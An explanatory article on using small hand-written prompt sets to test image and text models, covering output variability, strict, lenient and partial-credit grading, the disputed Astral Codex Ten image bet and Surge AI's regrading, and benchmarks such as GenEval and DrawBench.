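# Small hand-written prompt sets as tests of generative models, and strict versus lenient grading

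## What a small prompt test is and how it is scored

A small prompt test is a way to find out what a generative AI model can do. Someone writes a short list of requests, called prompts, gives each one to the model, and checks by eye or with a simple program whether the result matches the prompt. A generative model learns patterns from a very large body of text, pictures or other data and produces new material of the same sort. A prompt is usually a sentence or two of ordinary language. A text-to-image model turns it into a picture, and a text model turns it into an answer, a story or a piece of code.

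People use small prompt tests to compare models, to argue about what the technology can and cannot do, and occasionally to settle bets. Two testers can give the same prompts to the same model and, in good faith, report different results, because the model's outputs vary and because the testers score them differently.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Many image models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so a new seed gives a new picture. *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) found that a given seed tends to place objects in the same areas of the frame, whatever the objects are. A seed that tends to produce a four-part grid helps with a request for four things, and one that tends to produce a vertical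 layout helps with "on top of". Seeds that place everything in a small region tend to lose objects altogether. An image model can therefore fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with the same prompt.

Text models vary for a different reason. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step they compute a probability for every possible next token and draw one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, yet users of online models still see different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces this mainly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different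 sum. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A tiny difference in a sum can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token may then differ too.

An attempt is one output that a model generates for one prompt. Evaluators often call it a "trial" instead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses that term and recommends several trials per item, because a single output is only a sample of what the model might have produced.

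### A handful of prompts and a full benchmark

A prompt set is the fixed list of requests that a tester gives to a model. A small hand-written set may hold five or twenty prompts. A research benchmark usually holds hundreds or thousands, and nobody writes them all from scratch. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) fills templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" with words from fixed lists to produce about 550 image prompts. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) takes 1,060 prompts from existing datasets, including some that real users had typed. For text models, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

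A short set costs almost nothing by comparison, and a tester can run it within minutes of a new model's release. Anyone can also look at every prompt and output and disagree with a particular grade, which hardly anyone does with a thousand pictures. Automated benchmarks already save resources, and a handful of prompts saves considerably more. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST, says automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

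A small test covers little, and its result is easy to dispute. One lucky picture moves the score by 20 percentage points in a test of five prompts, but by only a tenth of a point in a test of a thousand. *VisualPrompter* (2025), a paper on improving image prompts, argues that the luck of the seed averages out over a thousand varied prompts, and that seeds mostly affect layout and have little effect on content. The second argument is less reassuring for a short test, because layout is often part of the content a prompt asks for, such as a cup on a book rather than next to it. Li and colleagues found that seeds matter for this kind of request.

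The number of items a test needs depends on what the tester wants to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using sets of two to five items only for exploration, to try things out by hand and get a first impression, and reporting results from other items. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for teams that build systems able to carry out tasks with software tools, calls 20 to 50 simple tasks a great start, because early in development each change to a system tends to have a large effect, which a small sample can reveal. The two recommendations are compatible. A short set can reveal that one model draws hands with separate fingers and another doesn't, but it can't show which of two good models is slightly better.

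### Five choices that fix the result

The tester must decide which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow, what counts as meeting a condition, how to combine the grades for conditions and prompts into a result, and who grades. A condition is one requirement in a prompt that can be checked on its own, such as an object, a colour or a position.

The prompts determine what the test is about and, through their wording, whether it is fair. Anthropic suggests that two experts, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict on a good task, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader will check. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the checking program looked in one particular place, so a model could do the work and still fail. Rewording a prompt until the model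 gets it right and then reporting that success also skews the result, which then partly reflects how long the tester kept trying. In its guide, the International Network therefore advises evaluators to tune their wording on one group of items and report results on another.

The number of attempts matters because outputs vary. Judging only the best of ten pictures is an easier test than requiring all ten to be right. If the tester looks at a single picture, the result depends a good deal on chance.

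Grading also requires deciding what ordinary words mean, such as whether "a cup" means exactly one cup. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI grader of images, under which "a cat" means exactly one cat. The instructions also allow elements that the prompt never mentioned, as long as nothing contradicts it, so a lamp next to the cat is fine but a second cat is an error. Position words need a definition too. In *GenEval*, one object counts as being to the left of another only if the two are a minimum distance apart, in proportion to their size. Other readings would be defensible. It is probably most important to write the reading down before the outputs arrive, when nobody yet knows which reading would favour which model.

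Testers have to combine the judgments both within each prompt and across the set. Within a prompt, Ghosh and colleagues count an image as correct only if it renders every element correctly, while Cho and colleagues average the answers. Zhou and colleagues report both the share of prompts with every instruction followed and the share of individual instructions followed. The step across prompts is easier to overlook. If a tester pools all the conditions, a prompt with six of them counts six times as much as a prompt with one, whereas scoring each prompt first makes them count equally.

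The last step is grading, which can be done by people, a program or a judge model (an AI model that grades another model's outputs). People are slow and expensive, but evaluators still use their grades as the standard for checking the other methods. A program is fast and gives the same verdict each time, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer takes an unexpected form. A judge model handles free-form work better, but its verdict may change from one run to the next.

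### A worked example: a blue cup on a red book

Suppose the prompt is "a blue cup on a red book". Cho and colleagues recommend splitting a prompt into the smallest possible yes-or-no questions, because a "no" to "is there a blue cup?" leaves it unclear whether the cup is missing or merely the wrong colour. Split up in this way, the prompt has five conditions:

1. There is a cup.
2. There is a book.
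3. The cup is blue.
4. The book is red.
5. The cup is on the book.

Four attempts at the prompt might turn out as follows. Output A shows a blue cup standing on a closed red book, with a lamp in the background that the prompt did not mention. Output B shows a turquoise cup standing on a red book. Output C shows a blue cup and a red book side by side on a table. Output D shows a red cup standing on a blue book.

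A strict grader passes an output only if it clearly meets every condition as worded. A lenient grader passes an output that meets most of the conditions, or meets them on a generous reading. In this example, the lenient grader accepts neighbouring colours and allows one missed condition out of five. Partial credit is a score that rises with the share of conditions met, with each condition here worth a fifth of the total.

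| Output | Conditions clearly met | Strict | Lenient | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blue cup on red book, with lamp | 5 of 5 | pass | pass | 100% |
| B: turquoise cup on red book | 4 of 5 | fail | pass | 80% |
| C: blue cup beside red book | 4 of 5 | fail | pass | 80% |
| D: red cup on blue book | 3 of 5 | fail | fail | 60% |
| All four outputs | 16 of 20 | 25% | 75% | 80% |

The same four pictures can score 25%, 75% or 80%, depending on the grading rule. Each figure accurately describes the outputs, but a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell which rule produced it.

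Partial credit gives a higher figure here than either strict or lenient grading, because output D earns 60% despite getting the colours the wrong way round. Ghosh and colleagues call this mistake "swapping", and they call the related one, in which a colour turns up on something in the background, "leakage". Output D contains everything the prompt mentions but doesn't put the right colour on the right object, which is arguably the main thing a prompt like this one tests. Conditions that nearly any picture would meet, such as the presence of a cup, raise the average.

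There is still a decent argument for counting partial successes. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support system that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. This system is better than one that fails at the start, and grading both as "fail" hides the difference. Likewise, output D is much closer to the request than a picture of a bicycle would be. Such differences are useful to a developer who wants to know whether the next version is improving, but less useful to someone who wants to know if the model can do what the prompt says.

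Averages also need a rule for questions about missing objects. Suppose a fifth picture shows a red book and no cup. Asking whether the cup is blue makes no sense, so Cho and colleagues skip any question that depends on an object that isn't there. The picture scores two out of five if skipped questions count as "no", or two out of three if they are left out of the calculation.

"Lenient" can refer to different rules. If the lenient grader had required only a majority of the conditions, output D would have passed by meeting three of the five, and the lenient result would have been 100%.

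### Lenient rules in practice, and wrong grades

Published tests of text models use both kinds of leniency. Zhou and colleagues have a strict and a loose setting, and the loose one still applies every instruction but is generous about presentation. It checks the original reply and versions with the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and accepts the reply if any version follows the instruction. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, still uses this scheme but also requires replies to be coherent and in the appropriate language, which the prompt may not state. *SciIF* (2026), a test built on university-level science problems, is lenient in the other way. It marks some of the required points as main and others as secondary, and its loose mode requires only the main ones, each judged as strictly as before.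 In the cup example, B passes because the grader reads "blue" generously, and C passes because the grader waives a whole condition.

Either kind can be a sensible fix, because strict grading also makes mistakes. It can produce a false fail, a grade that rejects a right output. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model writes that sentence in bold, a program that compares the raw text finds the formatting marks and reports a failure. The loose check, however, makes false passes more likely, where a wrong output is accepted. If a reply runs over its word limit, deleting the first line may bring it under, and the program then passes it. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

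Both terms assume that there is a right answer. There is one for the email, since anyone reading it can see that the sentence is in its place. But whether failing the turquoise cup is a false fail depends on whether "blue" includes turquoise, and if the test's author never said, looking at the picture more carefully won't settle it.

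## A bet settled by five image prompts

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet that an image model would get at least three of five difficult prompts right. A few months later he claimed to have won, but the data company Surge AI looked at the pictures and disagreed. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) describes the dispute and a second test that Surge ran in January 2024. Edwin Chen founded Surge, so this is a critic's account, and it gives Alexander's case in a single sentence.

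### The terms

Each prompt asks for an artistic style and a person in some setting, plus an animal or object with an odd detail. The prompts contain 33 conditions in total, counted the same way as in the example of the blue cup on the red book.

| Prompt | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | stained glass; a woman; in a library; a raven; on her shoulder; a key; in the raven's mouth | 7 |
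| Cat | oil painting; a man; in a factory; a cat; the man is looking at the cat; a top hat; on the cat | 7 |
| Llama | digital art; a child; a llama; the child is riding it; through a desert; a bell; on the llama's tail | 7 |
| Fox | 3D render; an astronaut; in space; a fox; the astronaut is holding the fox; the fox is wearing lipstick | 6 |
| Farmer | pixel art; a farmer; in a cathedral; a basketball; the ball is red; the farmer is holding it | 6 |

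The model gets ten attempts at each prompt. It passes a prompt if at least one of the ten images has the scene "perfectly correct", and passing three of the five prompts wins the bet. Each image is graded strictly, so one that meets six of seven conditions doesn't count. The overall threshold is lenient, because three correct images out of fifty are enough if each is for a different prompt.

The terms, as Chen reports them, don't specify who judges, what "perfectly correct" means, or whether the tester may change a word in a prompt, and all three gaps mattered later.

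According to Chen, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts at the time of the bet. OpenAI's paper on the method behind it, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), gives a likely reason. The method passes the prompt through CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. The paper suggests that this representation doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object. When a prompt asked for two cubes of different colours, the model often mixed up the colours. Prompts for a hat on the cat rather than the man, or a bell on the tail rather than the neck, probably run into a similar problem.

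### The claim of victory and the objections

Alexander claimed that pictures from Imagen, a Google image model, satisfied the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) announced the model in May 2022 in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* but declined to publish its code or a demo, so Chen overstates its availability by writing that Google "released" it a few months after the bet. The first public demo came in November, inside a Google app, and The Verge described the requests it accepted as constrained (quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen*). Somebody with private access presumably ran the five prompts. Chen doesn't say who, or how many images they made for each prompt, and ordinary readers couldn't repeat the test.

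Chen objects to four of the five sets of pictures. His objections to the raven and the fox don't affect the bet, because Alexander hadn't claimed those prompts. The other two do, because Alexander had claimed only the three prompts he needed, and losing one would undo the win.

In the raven pictures, Chen found no raven on the robot's shoulder and no key in a raven's mouth. The prompt asks for a woman, so the robot had replaced her. A lenient reader could accept the robot, and perhaps a raven perched nearby, but would also have to excuse the missing key. In the fox pictures, Chen saw no lipstick. A lenient reader might accept a reddish mouth, or point out that the prompt's grammar allows the astronaut to be wearing the lipstick.

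The llama is more serious because Alexander counted it. Chen says that no llama had a bell on its tail. One could reply, within the terms of the bet, that some small shape near the tail really is a bell and that Chen dismissed it too quickly. But a bell elsewhere on the animal isn't close enough, even if the model got most of the request right, because the bet required the image to be perfectly correct.

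Chen complains that nobody in the basketball pictures was recognisably a farmer, most of the balls weren't red, and the cathedral was dubious. But the terms require only one good picture, so the colour of most of the balls doesn't matter if a red one appears in a picture with no other fault. Somebody else might also accept the cathedral, especially in pixel art.

The remaining question is whether the figure counts as a farmer. The prompt doesn't mention overalls or a straw hat, and a farmer visiting a cathedral might well dress like anyone else. But if any person can pass as a farmer, the word adds nothing to the prompt. It seems fair to expect some visible sign of farming, though the terms of the bet don't require one.

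Chen lists no fault in the cat pictures, so by his account Imagen passed at most one of the three prompts it needed. If he describes the llama pictures accurately, failing that prompt was enough to defeat the claim, regardless of how the farmers are judged.

Ordinary raters don't always find a caption fully accurate, even when a person wrote it for the photograph they are shown. Saharia and colleagues showed people captioned photographs from a standard collection and asked whether the caption accurately described the picture, scoring "yes" as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. The real photographs averaged 91.9, and Imagen's pictures for the same captions averaged 91.4. The bet had no "somewhat" option, so a judge with doubts still had to decide either way.

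### Surge AI's grading in January 2024

For the second test, Surge generated ten images per prompt with DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, and ten with Midjourney, a competing image model. Five of the company's human evaluators rated the accuracy of each of the 100 images. Chen reports one verdict per image but doesn't explain how he combined the five ratings, so readers can't tell whether a pass required three votes or five. He also doesn't specify the version of Midjourney.

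| Prompt | Imagen, 2022: claimed by Alexander | Imagen, 2022: fault found by Chen | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Midjourney, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | yes | none listed | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Farmer | yes | farmer, ball colour, cathedral | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama | yes | no bell on tail | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Raven | no | not on shoulder, no key in mouth | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
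| Fox | no | no lipstick | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts, one fewer than the bet required. Midjourney passed none. Most of its fox pictures fused the fox and the astronaut into one creature, and one of its farmer pictures had a basketball for a sun and trees growing out of basketballs. Chen also objects that most of its llama pictures don't look like digital art. That is an odd condition to fail, since anything an image model produces is literally digital, but it hardly matters because none of the llamas had bells.

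The DALL-E 3 result is less secure than "two out of five" suggests. Its two farmer passes depend on the colour of the ball, and Chen concedes that even the red ones could have been more obviously red. A judge who insisted on an unmistakable red would have failed both pictures and left the model with one prompt. Meanwhile, two of the fox pictures came close. A judge who let either of them through would have given DALL-E 3 its third prompt, and Alexander would have won. The same 50 pictures can therefore support one, two or three passes, and it takes only a small change in strictness to get from one to another. (A rule that required all ten attempts to succeed would have given zero, because of a single cat without a hat.)

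Surge also had an interest in how people saw the exercise. The company sells human evaluation of AI models, and Chen's post offers its services for judging further bets. Overturning a blogger's quick verdict with a careful human one is good advertising for that business. Surge had also taken a side on the Imagen pictures before it presented itself as a third-party judge. Vinn and Hu (2025), in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, a Reuters report, name Google and OpenAI among Surge's customers. They don't say whether either company was a customer in January 2024, and failing a customer's model would be an unlikely way to favour it. None of this shows that the grades are wrong. Chen publishes sample pictures and gives reasons for the close calls, so readers can check part of the work.

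These scores are out of date. Chen himself expected the bet to be won by 2025, and image models have improved a great deal since his test. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models from 1 to 10 on how well their pictures matched the prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 8.96, and its predecessor, GPT Image 1, averaged 5.48.

The old kinds of mistake haven't quite disappeared. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) gave four models one attempt at each of 48 long descriptions of photographs, which an AI model had picked as especially hard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image came first with 84.8 points out of 100. It missed an average of half a requirement per prompt, mostly by getting counts or spatial relations wrong. AI models did all the grading, with no human check, so the exact figures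 deserve some caution. Neither study used the five prompts of the bet.

### Two pictures of a fox

Chen knew that the fox verdict would be controversial, and he singles out two of DALL-E 3's ten attempts, numbers 5 and 7. His test is whether someone who saw the picture without knowing the prompt would think that the astronaut was holding the fox, or that the fox was wearing lipstick. To run this test, Surge showed the two pictures to members of its image team, whose usual job is to write detailed prompts, and asked them to describe what they saw. Chen prints two typical descriptions of each picture.

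For number 5, one person described a fox in red lipstick floating just in front of an astronaut. The other described the fox floating next to the astronaut and didn't mention lipstick. For number 7, both people wrote that the astronaut was holding the fox, but one saw what looked like a cherry coming out of its mouth and the other saw its tongue sticking out. If a grader accepts both pictures as 3D renders, each seems to meet five of the six conditions, with number 5 missing the holding and number 7 the lipstick. Under partial credit, they would be among the better results in the test.

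Asking people who haven't seen the prompt is a clever check. A grader who has just read "a fox wearing lipstick" is looking for lipstick and will probably accept a red smudge on the fox's mouth, while someone without the prompt has to work out what the smudge is. For number 7, the answers were a cherry and a tongue, which is decent evidence that the model hadn't drawn recognisable lipstick.

A detail missing from a description is weaker evidence, because people may skip details that they would readily confirm if asked. Only one of the two people who described number 5 mentioned the lipstick, but the other may have seen it too. The case against number 5 therefore depends on the word "floating", which both of them used and which suggests that nobody was holding the fox. Chen doesn't say how many people took part or how he chose the typical descriptions.

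He also reports the check only for these two failures, not for any of the passes. It would have been interesting to see whether people who hadn't read the farmer prompt called the ball red or orange, and the man a farmer. Recognition without the prompt is a stricter standard than the bet's wording requires, since a scene can be correct even if a stranger couldn't name it. If Surge applied this standard only to near misses, it could only reduce the number of passes.

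*DALL-Eval* (2022) automates the same idea. It has a captioning model describe each generated picture, then measures how closely the description matches the original prompt. It also tests whether another model can pick out the right prompt from among 99 random ones. Both disputed fox pictures would probably score well on the second test, since few random captions involve a fox and an astronaut. Such a measure can show that a picture is roughly on topic, but the dispute in the bet was by then about details such as lips.

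### Colour, wording and a changed prompt

Looking more closely at the pictures resolves only some of the disputes over them. A missing object is usually the easiest to judge, and the lack of a key in Midjourney's raven pictures is hard to defend. Tiny objects, such as the cherry, are harder to judge. A wrong relation is often as plain as a missing object, as when a raven sits somewhere other than on a shoulder. But a word like "holding" may need a definition, for example that at least one hand must touch the animal and appear to support it. With that rule, two graders would probably agree about the floating fox.

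Colour is harder because red shades into orange without a natural border, and the choice of a basketball makes this worse. *GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested image models on more than 44,000 prompts about colour and found that the models struggled more with kinds of object that have a strong colour of their own, such as fruit and vegetables. Most people picture a basketball as orange, so a model trained on ordinary photographs is plausibly biased toward orange too. This makes the prompt a good test, but it also tends to produce balls whose colour graders will argue about. *GenColorBench* handles borderline shades by isolating the object's pixels and comparing them with a standard set of named colours. A bettor could do the same, or attach a colour chart to the terms.

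"A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" is ambiguous, because either the cat or the man could be wearing the hat. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) collected 1,200 ambiguous image prompts in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, and 243 of them have this sort of structure. In one example, a girl hits a boy holding a birthday cake, and either child could have the cake. They also labelled readings as commonsensical or not, and point out that a user may well want the strange one.

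Most of Surge's evaluators took the prompt to mean that the cat wears the hat. That is probably right given how odd the other four prompts are, though common sense would put the hat on the man. Chen acknowledges the ambiguity. Midjourney would have passed at most one prompt under either reading, but requiring the hat to be on the man would have put DALL-E 3's nine passes on this prompt in doubt.

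Mehrabi and colleagues suggest asking the user which reading they mean and adding the answer to the prompt. In a bet, that would change the prompt and might make the task easier. Writing the intended reading into the grading rules avoids this by leaving the prompt as it was. Relying on an AI grader to resolve the ambiguity probably wouldn't help. *CCG Diffusion* (2026), a paper on ambiguous image prompts, notes that models that take both images and text still can't reliably use an image to resolve an ambiguous sentence.

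The robot in the raven pictures raises a dispute about the test itself, because even a flawless picture of a robot with a raven on its shoulder wouldn't show what the prompt requested. Chen mentions the robot only in passing and doesn't explain it. Saharia and colleagues reported that Imagen had serious limitations with people, which may be related to the substitution. When raters had to choose the more realistic of two pictures, one real and one by Imagen, they chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, and about 44% after the researchers removed pictures of people.

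That suggests that swapping in a robot could make a picture look better, but it is less clear that the swap makes the rest of the prompt easier to follow. In the same study, Imagen scored 91.4 for matching the caption with people included and 92.1 without them, a difference within the margin of error. Alexander could reasonably argue that a robot tests the placing of ravens and keys as well as a woman does. But the study's captions described ordinary photographs, and the bet's prompts were much stranger. The terms also called for a woman, and anyone who had bet against him could fairly ask for the prompt to be run again as written.

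## Hand-written prompt sets for image models

The prompts in Alexander's bet are hard mostly because they combine many odd details. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) instead wrote fourteen prompts to test particular things they suspected the model couldn't do.

### Fourteen prompts aimed at weaknesses

"A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring" mainly tests counting. A prompt about a couple caught in a downpour "with no umbrellas" tests negation, which had already been difficult for text models. "An old man is talking to his parents" describes an ordinary scene, but a correct picture has to show two people even older than the man, a detail the model has to infer.

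A prompt that looks hard can be easy for a model that saw many similar pictures in training. OpenAI hadn't published details of the training data, so Marcus and colleagues used Google's image search as a substitute. They searched for three draft captions to see how easily they could find matching pictures, then dropped two and changed the third. This check is rough because the training data may contain pictures that a search engine doesn't find.

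Marcus and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, the default at the time. For five of the fourteen prompts, at least one image met the whole request, but no prompt succeeded in all ten. They don't list the five, and their comments on the pictures don't fully settle which ones they were. They clearly accept at least one image for three prompts: a flowery red basketball in front of a blue one, an elephant behind a tree, and the couple in the rain. Three other prompts are borderline. One picture has seven pieces of pear, but they couldn't all have come from the same pear. Another shows a tomato, a pumpkin and "perhaps" a fork stuck into the pumpkin. Two show wild turkeys through something like a screen, but it isn't clearly the screen door the prompt required. A strict reader would count three prompts as passed, and a lenient reader would count six.

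The model did well on everything in the pear prompt except the number. All ten pictures show pieces of pear and eight arrange them in a ring, but only one has seven pieces. Marcus and colleagues had thought the model might draw jewellery, because a Google search for the caption returned only rings set with pear-cut diamonds, but none of the pictures show any.

The researchers also misjudged which part of a prompt would be difficult. The prompt described a man standing in the shadow of a maple tree on a January afternoon in New England, and they thought the model might wrongly give the tree leaves. The model drew a bare tree every time but never put the man in its shadow, so the prompt fails under strict grading.

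One caption described a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, with the donkey holding the rope in its mouth and a cat jumping over it. DALL-E 2's content filter blocked the caption, probably because "tug-of-war" contains the word "war". The researchers replaced the name with a description in which the animals are playing a game and each holds one end of the rope. All ten pictures contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but no octopus had eight legs and no picture got more than one of the relations right. The new wording was a reasonable substitute, but it changed the test, because it made the prompt longer and the model no longer had to know what tug-of-war looks like. DALL-E 2 might have done better or worse on the original caption.

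They ran the prompt about the couple three times. The first run produced ten realistic pictures, of which six were right. Two had umbrellas, one seemed to be set indoors, and in one the rain might have stopped. OpenAI's rules didn't allow the researchers to publish realistic pictures of people who might be recognisable, so they repeated the prompt as an oil painting. Five of those pictures were right and five had umbrellas. A third run used a nearly identical caption, which they forgot to save, and gave two correct pictures and eight with umbrellas. With ten pictures per run, chance alone could produce these differences, though the change of style may have contributed. Someone who saw only the third run would think the model much worse at negation than someone who saw only the first.

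### Short prompts and control prompts

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, criticised earlier tests of this kind for using few prompts, using long and complex ones, or relying on their authors' intuitions about the pictures. They quote the donkey prompt as an example of what they wanted to avoid. Their own prompts were as short as "a box on a knife", so when a picture fails one like that, there is little doubt about what went wrong.

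"Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation" tests DALL-E 2 on fifteen relations, from "in" and "under" to "kicking" and "helping". Each relation has five prompts, made by drawing pairs at random from a list of twelve objects and characters, with a few restrictions to keep the results sensible. DALL-E 2 generated 18 images for each of the 75 prompts. Each of 169 participants then saw the images for ten prompts and selected the ones that matched the prompt. On average, they selected about 22% of the images.

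The average for a single relation could hide large differences between prompts. For "touching", agreement was 87% when a child touched a bowl but 11% when a monkey touched an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suspect that the model had simply seen many pictures of children with bowls. Similarly, it easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. A test with only one prompt about touching could therefore have produced a very high or very low score, depending on the prompt.

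The raters may also have been generous. Conwell and Ullman think prompts about "helping" did slightly better partly because people who have just read the word can usually persuade themselves that a picture of two robots touching shows help. They suggest showing the pictures without the prompt, as Surge later did with the fox.

A short prompt also becomes more informative when paired with a control, a nearly identical prompt without the suspected cause of the error. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) suspected that DALL-E 2 let a word affect unrelated parts of the picture. They asked for "a fish and a gold ingot", and all twelve pictures showed a golden fish. When they removed the word "gold", none did. Without the control, one could argue that DALL-E 2 usually draws golden fish anyway.

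One of their other controls is weaker. "A zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in ten of twelve pictures, which the researchers link to the zebra's stripes. Their control was "a zebra and a gravel street", and none of those pictures had a crossing. But gravel streets rarely have crossings, so this result would be likely even if the zebra had no influence. "A horse and a street" would have been a better comparison. Rassin and colleagues wrote all these prompts by hand. A larger study would have to generate them automatically, which they acknowledge is difficult.

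### Rewording the prompt for each model

The researchers had to reword the donkey prompt, but some testers reword prompts as a matter of policy, to give each model a better chance. Shaun Pedicini publishes web pages that compare image models on hand-written tasks. Willison (2025), in *GenAI Image Editing Showdown*, describes one of these pages, where seven models attempt twelve edits to existing pictures. One task is to remove all the brown pieces of candy from a glass bowl, and only Qwen-Image-Edit succeeded. The task suits a small test because the result takes a few seconds to check and the model has to remove some of the candy without changing the rest.

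Another of Pedicini's pages is for models that generate images from text alone. One prompt describes a scene that probably appears in few existing pictures, in which two Prussian soldiers play ring toss by trying to throw metal rings over the spikes on each other's helmets.

Pedicini reportedly adapts the wording to each model. One prompt describes Alexander the Great riding into battle on a hippity-hop, a large bouncing ball with a handle. If a model fails a few times, the next version of the prompt calls the toy a space hopper, and a later one describes what it looks like. Extra attempts lower the model's score. GPT Image 2 reportedly needed one attempt at this prompt, while the smaller Z-Image Turbo needed fourteen.

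IMG.LY, a company that sells image-editing software, tests 15 models on 37 prompts and last ran the test in July 2026. Its *Methodology* requires that every model get exactly the same text and default settings, with fixed seeds where the model allows them and repeated samples where it doesn't. That comes to about three images per model and prompt. The company also publishes the requirements it checks. For example, for a vintage-style map of a harbour town with tiny labelled buildings, it requires the labels to be legible, which the prompt doesn't specify but most people would expect.

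IMG.LY also has an interest in the results. *Benchmark GenAI image models*, the company's page introducing the test, points out that no model scores five out of five and then recommends the company's editor for closing the gap. This interest doesn't obviously favour one model over another, but it gives the company a reason to prefer demanding prompts.

A fixed prompt measures what a user gets by typing that sentence, while adapting the prompt measures whether a patient user can get the picture at all. If a model fails with "hippity-hop" but draws the same toy when the prompt says "space hopper", the problem is the word, and a test with fixed wording can't distinguish that from an inability to draw the toy. But the result of adapting a prompt also depends on who adapts it. Someone who knows the model well will find the right phrase sooner, and readers can't repeat the test without every version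 of the prompt. Counting the attempts only partly solves this, because a model may need a second attempt due to an unlucky seed rather than an unfamiliar word.

Rewording prompts can greatly change how models compare. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge pictures made from the original *GenEval* benchmark's prompts and from longer, more detailed versions of them. With the original prompts, people accepted 73.1% of the pictures from Flux.1-dev and 93.1% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. With the longer versions, they accepted 95.3% and 96.7%, which reduced the gap from 20 percentage points to 1.4. The judges compared every picture with the original prompt, so the longer versions didn't change what counted as correct.

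Kamath and colleagues also note that recent image models often expand a prompt before drawing. A tester who sends every model the same sentence may therefore be testing the automatic rewriting as well as the drawing. That seems fair if the aim is to test what users get, but it means that a ban on tuning prompts applies only to the tester, because the automatic rewriting can still change them.

### From written scenes to templates

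Saharia and colleagues introduced a larger set, DrawBench, together with Imagen in 2022. It has 200 prompts in eleven categories, which cover problems such as counting, unusual colours, positions, rare words and writing inside the picture. In *No Concept Left Behind* (2025), Sameti, Mansourian and colleagues praised its short prompts for isolating particular kinds of error. They used the set to test an automated version of Pedicini's practice, in which a language model rewrites the prompt over ten rounds in response to scores for the pictures. An AI judge's average rating of how well the pictures matched the prompts rose from 0.72 to 0.83 out of 1, with no change to the image model.

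*TIFA* (2023) combines prompts from DrawBench and other test sets with captions of photographs, 4,000 texts in all. *GenEval*, by Ghosh and colleagues, instead fills templates at random from 80 kinds of object, 11 colours and counts from two to four.

The table below gives the 553 prompts by category, with two sets of results from 2023. The first is for IF-XL, which had the best overall score. For the second, Ghosh and colleagues searched a huge collection of existing images for the best match to each prompt and graded those matches instead of generated images.

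| Category | Prompts | IF-XL | Existing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | 97% | 89% |
| Two different objects | 99 | 74% | 22% |
| Two to four of the same object | 80 | 66% | 37% |
| One object in a given colour | 94 | 81% | 62% |
| One object above, below, left or right of another | 100 | 13% | 3% |
| Two objects in two different colours | 100 | 35% | 0% |
| Average of the six categories | 553 | 61% | 35% |

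The last column comes from a more thorough version of the image search that Marcus and colleagues tried on a few captions. An existing picture is nearly enough for the first category but hardly ever enough for the last two, so the last two categories are better tests of whether a model can combine things in new ways. The search probably missed some suitable pictures, though. It used CLIP, which probably gave it the same trouble with colours that DALL-E 2 has.

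Templated prompts are easier to grade than written scenes, because a program can be given the object, colour or position to check for and the wording is seldom ambiguous. Templates also supply enough similar prompts to reveal biases that a handful of pictures would hide. Ghosh and colleagues found, for example, that IF-XL tended to put the first object in a prompt to the left of the second, even though all four directions appeared equally often in the prompts. A tester who wrote only "a cup to the left of a book" would have overestimated the model's ability to position objects.

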